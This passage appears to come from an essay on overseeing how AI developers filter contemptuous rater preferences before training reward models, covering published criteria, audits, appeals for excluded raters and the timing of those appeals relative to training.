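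Whoever decides, outsiders need some way to catch abuse. Publishing the criteria is the easiest safeguard. It lets people object to a rule before it does harm, and it works best if the developer commits to the rule before looking at the ratings. A company that has announced it will exclude only open contempt can't easily switch to Dworkin's filter after seeing which one gives the result it prefers. The German commission wanted something similar for cars. It wanted guidance on programming to be as transparent as possible and reviewed by a suitable independent body.

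A developer can publish its criteria and still apply them dishonestly. A word like "resentful" is vague enough to be applied to the chief executive's critics. Hostile raters can also use published criteria to learn what to hide. The best compromise is probably to publish general criteria with a few worked examples, which people can dispute but can't use as a detailed guide to evasion.

Reporting the results with and without the filter gives outsiders more information. In the wedding case, they would see that the refusal still leads by 50 to 40 after preferences based on contempt are removed, and that the couple get help only if the religious objections are removed too. The decision therefore depends on a judgment about religion, not on the removal of a few bigots.

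A pattern across many cases would be even stronger evidence of abuse. Suppose a filter reverses the results of 30 out of 10,000 comparisons, and 24 of those 30 are about the developer's own products or executives. No single exclusion would prove abuse, but that concentration would be hard to explain innocently. An auditor would need the original ratings to check for it, so the developer should keep the ratings it excludes.

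To estimate how filtering would affect an assistant's behavior, a developer could train one reward model on all the ratings and another on only those left after filtering, then compare how they score the same replies. This costs much less than training two assistants. The rating counts for one comparison, before and after filtering, aren't enough to predict the assistant's behavior, because a reward model also generalizes from other comparisons.

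Publishing the unfiltered results can hurt the people they concern. If a company announced that 60 percent of its raters wanted two men to be refused help, some gay users would feel worse. Goodin's argument about dignity applies here, even if the contemptuous preferences do not prevail. The company could publish totals for broad subjects and give the details only to auditors.

An appeal helps raters whom the developer has misjudged. For example, a filter might flag a man as contemptuous of gay people because he gave low ratings to outputs about gay weddings. On appeal, he could explain that he opposes all weddings as a waste of money and gave low ratings to outputs about straight weddings too. He can appeal only if he knows he has been excluded, and someone outside the team that built the filter should hear his case, since that team has an interest in being right.

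The timing of a decision matters too, as Linda Sidoti Palmore's case shows. Before she had to give up her daughter in February 1983, she asked the Supreme Court to let the girl stay with her until it had considered the case, and the Court refused. She won in 1984, but by then her former husband was living with the girl in Texas. A Florida appeals court later cited the upheavals in the child's life as a reason not to move her again. According to McClain, the mother never regained custody.

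A rater who wins an appeal after the developer has finished training an assistant may gain little from it. The developer is unlikely to retrain the assistant for one person, and it can say that users are used to the current behavior. Appeals should therefore finish before training begins, or the developer should leave disputed ratings out of both sides of the count until the appeals are decided.

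None of this helps W, who doesn't know that anyone has rated replies about her. She can't appeal against a filter that let contempt through, just as the two men can't appeal against ratings they have never seen. An appeals process open only to raters would therefore correct wrongly excluded ratings but miss contempt that was wrongly let through. Organizations that represent people like W could bring complaints on their behalf, if they can test the assistant and see the criteria.
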